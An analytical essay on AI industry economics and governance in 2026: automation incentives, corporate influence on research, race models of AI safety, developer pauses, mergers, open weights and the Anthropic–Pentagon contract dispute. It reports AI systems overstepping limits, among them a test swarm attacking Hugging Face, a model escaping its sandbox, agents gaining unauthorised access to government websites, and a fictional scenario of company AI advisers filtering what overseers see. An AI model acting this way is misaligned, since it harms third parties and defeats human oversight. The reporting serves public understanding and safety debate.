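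Developers have their own reasons to build AI that automates work rather than tools that assist workers. The leading companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups make products that those companies will want to buy. Workers may resist tools that require them to learn new skills. Since long before anyone could sell it, the field has also pursued artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that can match or exceed people at nearly all mental work. A researcher with that goal sees a tool that still needs an expert as unfinished.

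Acemoglu and colleagues' argument is weakest on measurement. They concede that "no authoritative estimates exist" of how much investment goes to either kind of AI, and they rely on anecdotes and their own reading of the industry. In the abstract of their February 2026 policy paper, they write that the market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI. In the abstract of the working-paper version, they write only that the failures "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better.

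Their case also relies on AI making mistakes. They argue that an automated system has to be nearly flawless before people can leave it unsupervised, but an assistant can be useful while it still makes errors, just as a stethoscope is useful without diagnosing anything. This advantage shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites research by Bastani and Cachon suggesting that as AI improves, motivating people to oversee it properly becomes prohibitively expensive. If AI could also do the new tasks, there would be little pro-worker technology left to build. Acemoglu and his co-authors think AGI is distant and that planning only for its arrival is foolish.

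They suggest nine policies, several of which would work like the remedies in the two-project example:

- Use public spending on health care and education to favour tools that support nurses and teachers. US government insurance pays for 43% of health spending, and public money for 92% of school spending.
- Hire AI experts into government, so that agencies know what to ask for.
- Direct research grants towards AI that works well with people.
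- Award public money through competitive prizes instead of fixed specifications.
- Tax firms equally for hiring and training people and for buying equipment or software.
- Enforce competition law, so that start-ups have customers other than the dominant firms.
- Give workers a formal say in how employers use AI.
- Give people legal rights over the expertise that companies use to train AI.
- Loosen licensing rules that would stop a nurse with a good AI tool from doing some of a doctor's work.

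Spending on health care and education is the most powerful of these, because the government is already the main customer and can create demand without first proving a market failure. The grants are much weaker. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which can pay for good studies of how doctors use AI but is about 0.3% of what the industry expects to spend on chips and data centres in 2026. Most of the nine also need a government willing to act against companies that lobby it and supply its armed forces.

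### What company money does to research

The people who could develop alternatives increasingly work for the companies or with their funding. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented this change up to the early 2020s in a 2023 study in *Science*. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* gives their main figures. Companies recruited 21% of people with new AI doctorates in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. They built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. On one standard image-recognition test in 2021, company models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Across 20 such tests, companies had the best model, alone or with a university, 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022.

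These numbers show who had the resources, not who chose the topics. Ahmed's interviews bear more directly on that choice. Many researchers told him that they had given up lines of work because they lacked the compute and engineers to compete with companies, according to beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*. Brookings also cites a 2020 study which found that company researchers concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and paid less attention to ethics and health care.

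*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors, 2025) used acknowledgements to identify who funded 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. It counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, so the category is wider than the "Big Tech" in the title. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers between 2018 and 2022.

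Papers with company money had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for unfunded papers. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a similar finding that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others. The gap may arise because companies pick good researchers or give them better equipment. Funding type also predicts little about how often any particular paper is cited. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

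The same data offer only weak support for the idea that company money changes what researchers study. Industry-funded papers made 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for unfunded ones. The four most-cited fields were the same for all three groups. Industry-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, but this preference for their own group was even stronger among publicly funded and unfunded papers. The study can't distinguish whether company money has little effect on topics or its effect had already spread to other researchers by 2018. It also leaves out in-house research that companies publish on their own websites or don't publish at all.

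Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, explain how a company could shift a research field without asking anyone to lie. Scientists differ in their methods and hunches. A company can fund those whose honest work tends to suit it, without interfering in their research. The funding helps them publish more, win promotion and become the editors and reviewers who judge other scientists' work. Makers of drugs for irregular heartbeats once funded scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and the money helped many of them become prominent.

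A company that controls the data can also influence what outside researchers find. Meta worked with academics on a study of Facebook during the 2020 US election, and later disclosed that it had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content on its platforms at the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone measures its pollution. They also found that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who had received its grants or fellowships, while only 472 papers by independent academics acknowledged Meta's funding. Because one figure counts people and the other counts papers, the comparison suggests that some disclosures are missing but doesn't show how many.

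The gap in resources is large. Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, most of it presumably on products. If it spent 0.6% of that on studying its effects on people, it would match everything the US government gave in grants for misinformation research during the four years of the Biden administration. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors want stricter disclosure, independent ethical review of company experiments, legal rights of access to data, and an international panel modelled on the one for climate change. They argue from cases, mostly about social media, and don't measure how much industry has distorted AI research.

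Researchers who receive company money don't always agree with the companies. The MIT project behind the Brookings article receives grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture, and in the paper on pro-worker AI, Autor acknowledges support from a Google fellowship programme. These exceptions are compatible with selection, which only has to favour company-friendly work on average.

The most direct evidence of which AI developers choose to build would be how much they spend on making it safe compared with making it more capable. No public measure of this appears to exist for 2026. It would be hard to construct, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. The hours of chip time each research team receives would be easier to compare than budgets, but only the developers have those records.

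### Would other owners have built the same thing?

Myers West makes the strongest version of the claim that companies chose the direction of AI development. She argues that for more than a decade a few firms have shaped careers in AI research and influenced which work earns prestige at conferences and counts as leading-edge. In her account, these firms built their computing infrastructure and data collections for a business based on surveillance, and now favour ever larger models, which need resources that only they can provide.

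Many engineers would argue that large models won because they worked. Developers with very different owners, in the United States and in China, have all converged on them. This could be because few other methods would work as well, or because the developers are chasing the same test scores and customers. A fair trial would give other methods the same compute and engineering talent, and judge them on tasks chosen in advance by people outside the industry. No one has run such a trial at the scale of a frontier model. Even if large models won it, the result would help explain why developers build them more than what they are used for, since the same model can help a cleaner or monitor one.

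Most of the paying customers for AI are employers, so any demand for automation partly reflects what is good for them and not for their staff. It may also reflect a trap that nobody designed. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm automates to gain on its rivals and ignores the sales those rivals lose when its dismissed workers spend less. All the firms end up with lower profits, so even a planner who cared nothing for workers would want less automation. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes how expectations alone could produce this. A firm can pay for automation by the unit, whereas reorganising jobs around AI is a long commitment that pays off only if customers have money to spend. Firms that expect others to automate therefore expect weak consumer spending and automate too, while keeping people is profitable for firms that expect others to keep and train theirs.

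In both models, the result does not depend on a few powerful owners, so replacing them would change nothing. Changing the buyer would test how much demand matters. If schools and hospitals placed large orders for tools that support their staff and developers promptly built them, that would suggest developers had been following their customers. If developers ignored profitable orders, their own preferences or beliefs would be the better explanation. Comparing similar firms with and without worker representatives on their boards would show whether giving employees a say changes what firms buy.

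The influence of engineers' beliefs is hard to separate from that of owners' interests, because owners hire engineers who share their goals. The ambition to build a machine that outthinks people is as old as AI research and predates today's companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, found other investors, adopted a different corporate structure, and built the same general kind of model. This suggests that people take their ideas with them to new companies, although competition and the need to attract similar customers could also explain the similarity.

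Following one team of researchers through a change of owner would be more informative. If the projects change while the people stay the same, the owner was deciding what to build. Meta's turn towards frontier AI in 2025 is only a partial case, because Mark Zuckerberg also changed much of the team, and he used his control to pursue the kind of model his competitors already had.

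## Why developers pursue advances they call dangerous, and whether fewer developers would be safer

Competition may also explain why companies keep building systems that their own leaders call dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, as the newsletter Tech Trenches noted in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Some critics attribute such warnings to marketing, but a developer who sincerely believed them could still release new models, either because other people would bear most of the harm or because holding back would achieve little while a rival went ahead.

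### Who pays for a catastrophe

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build a more capable system. The numbers are illustrative. If the system works, the developer gains 100 and society, including the developer, gains 150. If it causes a catastrophe, society loses 10,000. The developer bears only 50 of that, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Let p be the chance of catastrophe.

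The developer expects to gain if 100(1 − p) − 50p > 0, which means p < 100/150, or about 67%.

Society expects to gain if 150(1 − p) − 10,000p > 0, which means p < 150/10,150, or about 1.5%.

If the risk is between 1.5% and 67%, building the system benefits the developer on average but harms society. At a 10% risk, the developer's expected gain is 85 and society's expected loss is 865. The developer could therefore agree with its critics about the danger and still build the system.

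Making developers pay for the harm they cause would help only up to the amount they can pay. A company that stood to gain 100 and lose 1,000 would still accept a risk of up to 100/1,100, or about 9%. Conscience would also help only in part. A chief executive who gave society's loss a tenth of the weight he gave his own would also accept a risk of up to about 9%, six times the most that society would want him to accept.

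The conflict disappears if the risk is small enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the right choices can make the risks "very small". If he can get p below 1.5%, he and society want the same thing. But nobody can reliably measure p, and in practice the developer decides whether to build based on its own estimate.

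### If a rival goes ahead anyway

Suppose a rival will also build a similar system, whatever the first developer does, and that system also has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. If their methods are so similar that either both systems fail or neither does, the total risk is 10% whether or not the first developer holds back. The first developer would give up an expected gain of 90 by holding back and still face an expected loss of 5.

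If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, with both systems and 10% with one, so one developer's restraint reduces society's expected loss by 900. With ten such developers, one developer's restraint lowers the chance only from 65% to 61%. But four percentage points of a loss of 10,000 is about 400, still far more than the 150 society would gain from the extra system. So "someone else will do it anyway" is a good excuse only if the extra system adds very little risk, roughly 1.5 percentage points or less in this example.

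Developers often say that they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose the rival alone would run a 15% risk, the careful developer would run 10%, and whoever finishes first determines the outcome. If the careful developer were certain to finish first, its entry would cut the risk by a third. But its entry might make both hurry. If that raised the rival's risk to 20% and the careful developer's to 12%, and each had an even chance of winning, the average risk would be 16%, slightly higher than the 15% if the careful developer had stayed out.

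Amodei's case for Anthropic depends both on the company's own care and on its influence on rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Amodei accepts that a company can also exert this influence from second place, so the influence is a weak reason for trying to lead.

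### A model of the race

A race can be dangerous even if every competitor treats a catastrophe as its own problem. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

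Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is large, the teams are usually so far apart in skill that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

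Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

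s = μ/(en),

or full safety if μ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams cut the most corners. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team:

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. With a bigger lead, it can take more precautions without tempting the second team to overtake it by being reckless.

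Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the modellers, because a team that knows it is level with a rival can see that skipping a precaution could win the race.

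More teams can be safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. More knowledge can also lower the risk, which is an exception to the earlier finding. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's.

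AI developers can test one another's products and compare published scores, so the last column is probably closest to their situation. The model is less realistic in other ways. It has one race with one winner, whereas the lead in AI has changed every few weeks, which gives developers many chances to reward or punish one another's conduct. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but real customers will pay more for an AI system that reliably does what they ask. The model also treats every working AI as a success, even if its owner uses it to become a dictator.

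### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place before it trains or releases more capable models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule s = Δ/e, under which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

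In September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He said that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and he cited a July incident in which a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing access like that of employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on limits, and their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Coordination, he wrote, would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This supports the race argument because it implies that a company that slowed down alone would lose some of its advantage.

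The heads of rival companies were receptive. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting. Elon Musk backed Amodei but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would make misuse by customers harder, but it would also give developers exclusive access to those capabilities, which Forethought considers a risk factor for coups.

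Developers have stopped some work without waiting for an agreement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. The same month, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, in its words "at a real competitive cost", according to *ChatGPT Turns 4* in The Free Press Journal. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

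These pauses disprove the crudest version of the race argument, that competition prevents any developer from stopping, and fit the external-cost example better. Webtekno reported in *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* that OpenAI's September pause followed a series of security breaches in which its agents reached an outside chatbot service and gained unauthorised access to government websites. A developer bears more of the harm once it becomes public, because the developer may face investigations and lose customers. OpenAI may also have given up less than usual by pausing, because chips that are not training models can serve customers. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

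Anthropic's next delay is better evidence against the race argument. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. UA.News reports in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to work such as security and monitoring, with more than a hundred other employees to follow. Leads at the frontier have typically lasted about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could use up nearly all of one. However, smaller experiments continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

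Outsiders can't check how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its precautions are good enough. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before listing its shares, and it released two more models on 9 November. Tech Trenches still believes that the company changed its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

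In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Even so, the delay fits the race model, since a company that is ahead can give up some of its lead to take precautions. A pause would be harder to explain with the race model if the developer was behind, had suffered no incident, and paused in a way outsiders could confirm. The closest example is Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg said in September had delayed the launch of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but outsiders have only his account of the reasons.

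### Where the slowdown stood in December

At the start of December, Anthropic still planned to begin pretraining in January, and Amodei had said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress on safety. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Webtekno reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI's September pause was still in force.

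Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would follow once AI takes over AI research. Anthropic's rule would then add 84 days in total, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk. The legal version would add 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months.

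OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits could loosen as safeguards improve. They want shared standards so that careful developers do not fall behind careless ones, but propose no way to enforce those standards.

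They favour setting limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some gains in reasoning. OpenAI has promised to publish its own progress on this measure. In Armstrong's model, news of a developer's progress makes a close race more dangerous, unless the developers have already agreed on a limit. News about precautions can be shared without revealing who is ahead. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and embedded evaluators could reassure it about that.

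Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and offered Meta's own delay as an example, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He thinks each company can judge for itself when to wait. Meta's delay supports this view only if companies bear enough of the harm to judge well, and the external-cost example gives reason to doubt that they do.

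President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's appeal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If Trump is right, both countries have a strong reason to race, but Armstrong's model implies that racing is most dangerous in this situation, because each side regards the other's success as a disaster. Trump's administration later secured a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls, but the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI.

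Google kept releasing models during another company's pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. The pause therefore gave rivals time to gain on the company that paused, though it may still have reduced the total risk if each company's risks are separate.

Amodei rejects a complete pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Only the first reason is about rivals. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that every country joined. If he would, competition keeps him building; otherwise, he would probably keep building even without a competitor, and reducing the number of developers would not stop him.

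### One project or several

The race model gives one reason to want fewer developers. Another is that each additional developer makes it more likely that somebody will underestimate the danger. Suppose a project's true risk is too high, but each developer has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it acceptable. With one developer, the chance that somebody builds it is 20%, and with five who judge independently, it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. It doesn't depend on selfishness or competition, so more goodwill between developers would not remove it.

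A third consideration is security, since a spy who wants a model's weights needs to get into only one of the places that hold them. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Withstanding the most capable states would require the fifth. A government could protect one site more easily than half a dozen commercial ones, and a single project with no competitors would be under less pressure to sell dangerous capabilities to the public.

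Proposals differ on who would run such a project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. A year earlier, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis had proposed an international consortium with the sole right to develop the most advanced AI.

Belfield's proposal lies between these. The United States and its allies would form a partnership with companies, test it on a pilot project, increase investment gradually and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. He argues that the partnership would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one technology company or one country. Members would join partly to get advanced chips, which few companies can make. He expects such institutions to take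 years or decades to build, so his plan offers little help if AI takes over AI research soon.

Control of chips would make the partnership enforceable, but it would also let the partnership stop anyone else from building a rival. If its leaders abused their position, no independent developer would have an AI system capable of exposing them. A would-be ruler would gain far more by taking over the partnership than by taking over any single company today, which adds to Forethought's case against centralisation.

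Sharing control among several members might not prevent this. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, the US government fears China and merges all American AI development under a secret nine-member council. The leading company gets only three seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Eventually its systems draft most of the proposals and filter the information the other members see, and its executives get their way without seizing power. The other six members would need independent advice to notice this, and after the merger no other developer could supply it.

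Whether a merger reduces the total danger depends on how these risks compare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five competing developers together carry a 10% risk of an AI accident and a 1% risk that somebody uses AI to seize power, and that merging them into one project would cut the accident risk to 4%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the merger is safer as long as the project's risk of a power seizure stays below 7%. If a seizure is only half as bad as an accident, the limit rises to 13%. Nobody can estimate the real numbers with much confidence, but people who disagree about merging often disagree about one of them, usually because they disagree about whether AI or its owners are harder to control.

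A national merger would not end the race with other countries. In Armstrong's model, two bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities still run a 42% risk, compared with 67% for five. Halving the enmity among the five lowers the risk to 45%, nearly as low, and leaves several developers able to check one another. This result depends on the chosen numbers, but it is a good reason to try agreements before mergers. Developers who own shares in one another also have less to lose from a rival's success. Google's stake in Anthropic may make the race between them safer, though it gives competition authorities reason to worry.

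Agreements between developers also concentrate some power, because companies that jointly decide how fast AI will advance act as one on that decision, even if there are five of them. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are normally suspect under competition law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. The public would also need some say over any limit on the pace of AI, since companies could use it to protect their position as well as to prevent accidents.

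Altman has warned for most of the year about too few people controlling AI. In an August interview, he said he was afraid that a handful of companies or people would end up in control (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*). He thought that fear of losing control of AI could itself leave few people in control, because frightened people might give up a lot of liberty for safety. In November, he and Brockman wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" and that they wanted many companies to succeed.

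This argument serves the interests of a company that would lose its independence in a merger, but it could still be right. Competition gives customers a choice and gives each developer a reason to expose the others' failures, but it doesn't give the public a say in what all of them are building. Altman himself now calls for limits on every developer, which he says is "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

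### Publishing the weights

Open-weight models could spread power without relying on competition between a few companies, because a developer can't cut anyone off from a model it has published. A court or an opposition party could use one to examine a government's AI systems without a supplier's permission. Nearly all the major Chinese developers publish their weights, according to Wheatley, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to do the same. Nvidia would also profit, because everyone who runs a model needs chips. OpenAI has published two smaller models but keeps its most powerful ones closed. Anthropic has published none, and in July it refused to endorse open-weight models.

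David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), that openness alone does not disperse power. Published weights let people reuse and adapt a model, but a few large companies still control the computing power needed to train its successor or serve it to millions of people. Those companies can also benefit from improvements that outsiders make for free. Developers have published many capable models over the years, yet five companies still own most of the world's AI compute, which supports the argument.

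This objection applies more strongly to power over what developers build next than to power over people who already depend on AI. A hospital that runs a published model on its own machines may still rely on Nvidia for replacement chips, but no supplier can raise the model's price overnight or read the patients' records. Public computing centres could extend this protection to organisations that can't afford their own chips.

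Misuse is a more serious objection. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and the original developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. The publisher bears little of the resulting harm, so the external-cost problem applies to publishing as much as to building. A published model also helps defenders, who can use it to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. This works less well in biology, where somebody can release a pathogen in a day but a vaccine takes months to produce and distribute. The case for publishing is therefore much stronger for a model that can analyse budgets than for one that can design a virus, although a single general-purpose model may be able to do both.

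Publishing could also make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong's model, if everyone knows everyone's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, a lead of 0.6 leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If published weights helped the second team halve that lead, the risk would rise to 70%. Developers could reduce this effect by publishing only models well behind the frontier, but those models would do less to stop a leader from abusing its best model.

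## How companies and governments contend over AI's rules and uses

Governments can write rules that bind AI developers, and companies try to influence those rules. Governments also buy AI, and a large buyer can demand terms that ordinary customers would not get. Both kinds of contest intensified in the United States in 2026. Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, fought over how the military could use Claude, and two political networks funded largely by the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections.

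### Capture, lobbying and advice

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to constrain. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. Lobbyists try to persuade officials, who remain free to refuse. Lobbying becomes capture when officials stop judging for themselves, perhaps because they expect a job at the company or have no other source of information.

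Regulators also need expert advice, and much of it has to come from industry, since few people elsewhere know how to test a frontier model. This advice is less likely to lead to regulatory capture if critics can read and respond to it, and if the advisers don't profit from what they recommend.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, commissioned a Pentagon panel called Project Meridian in September 2026 to recommend future military technology. Its co-leaders include Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued, alleging that the panel violates a federal law on open meetings and balanced membership. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records but has not decided whether it broke the law.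 MITRE, the non-profit that runs the project, says that taking part gives nobody an advantage in government purchasing. Even if that is true of the bidding, the co-leaders could still influence what the department decides to buy.

### A contract with two exceptions

Anthropic had much less influence over the same department. US intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026),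 these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, software could combine purchased location records with public posts to build a file on every citizen, even if the government obtained each item legally.

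In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the dispute was largely about who could rule these uses out.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, or to designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

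Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Read literally, this barred even a company that made boots for the army from using Claude for its accounts. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", but they never reached an agreement.

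Agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped using Claude within days. But in April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The administration was still divided in September, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

### What the other suppliers did

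Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors and that none had raised these concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal around the time the talks collapsed. In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater".

OpenAI says its contracts also exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, as well as high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those clauses bind the government, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. But the clauses may instead let the government decide what counts as surveillance or an autonomous weapon. OpenAI's summary of its contracts is too short to tell which.

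The government had the stronger position because it could buy elsewhere. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations but kept the last two despite the penalties. The dispute changed which models the military uses, but there is no sign that it changed which capabilities any developer is building.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*) and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it in September, two to one.

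| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Does bad intent matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
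| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

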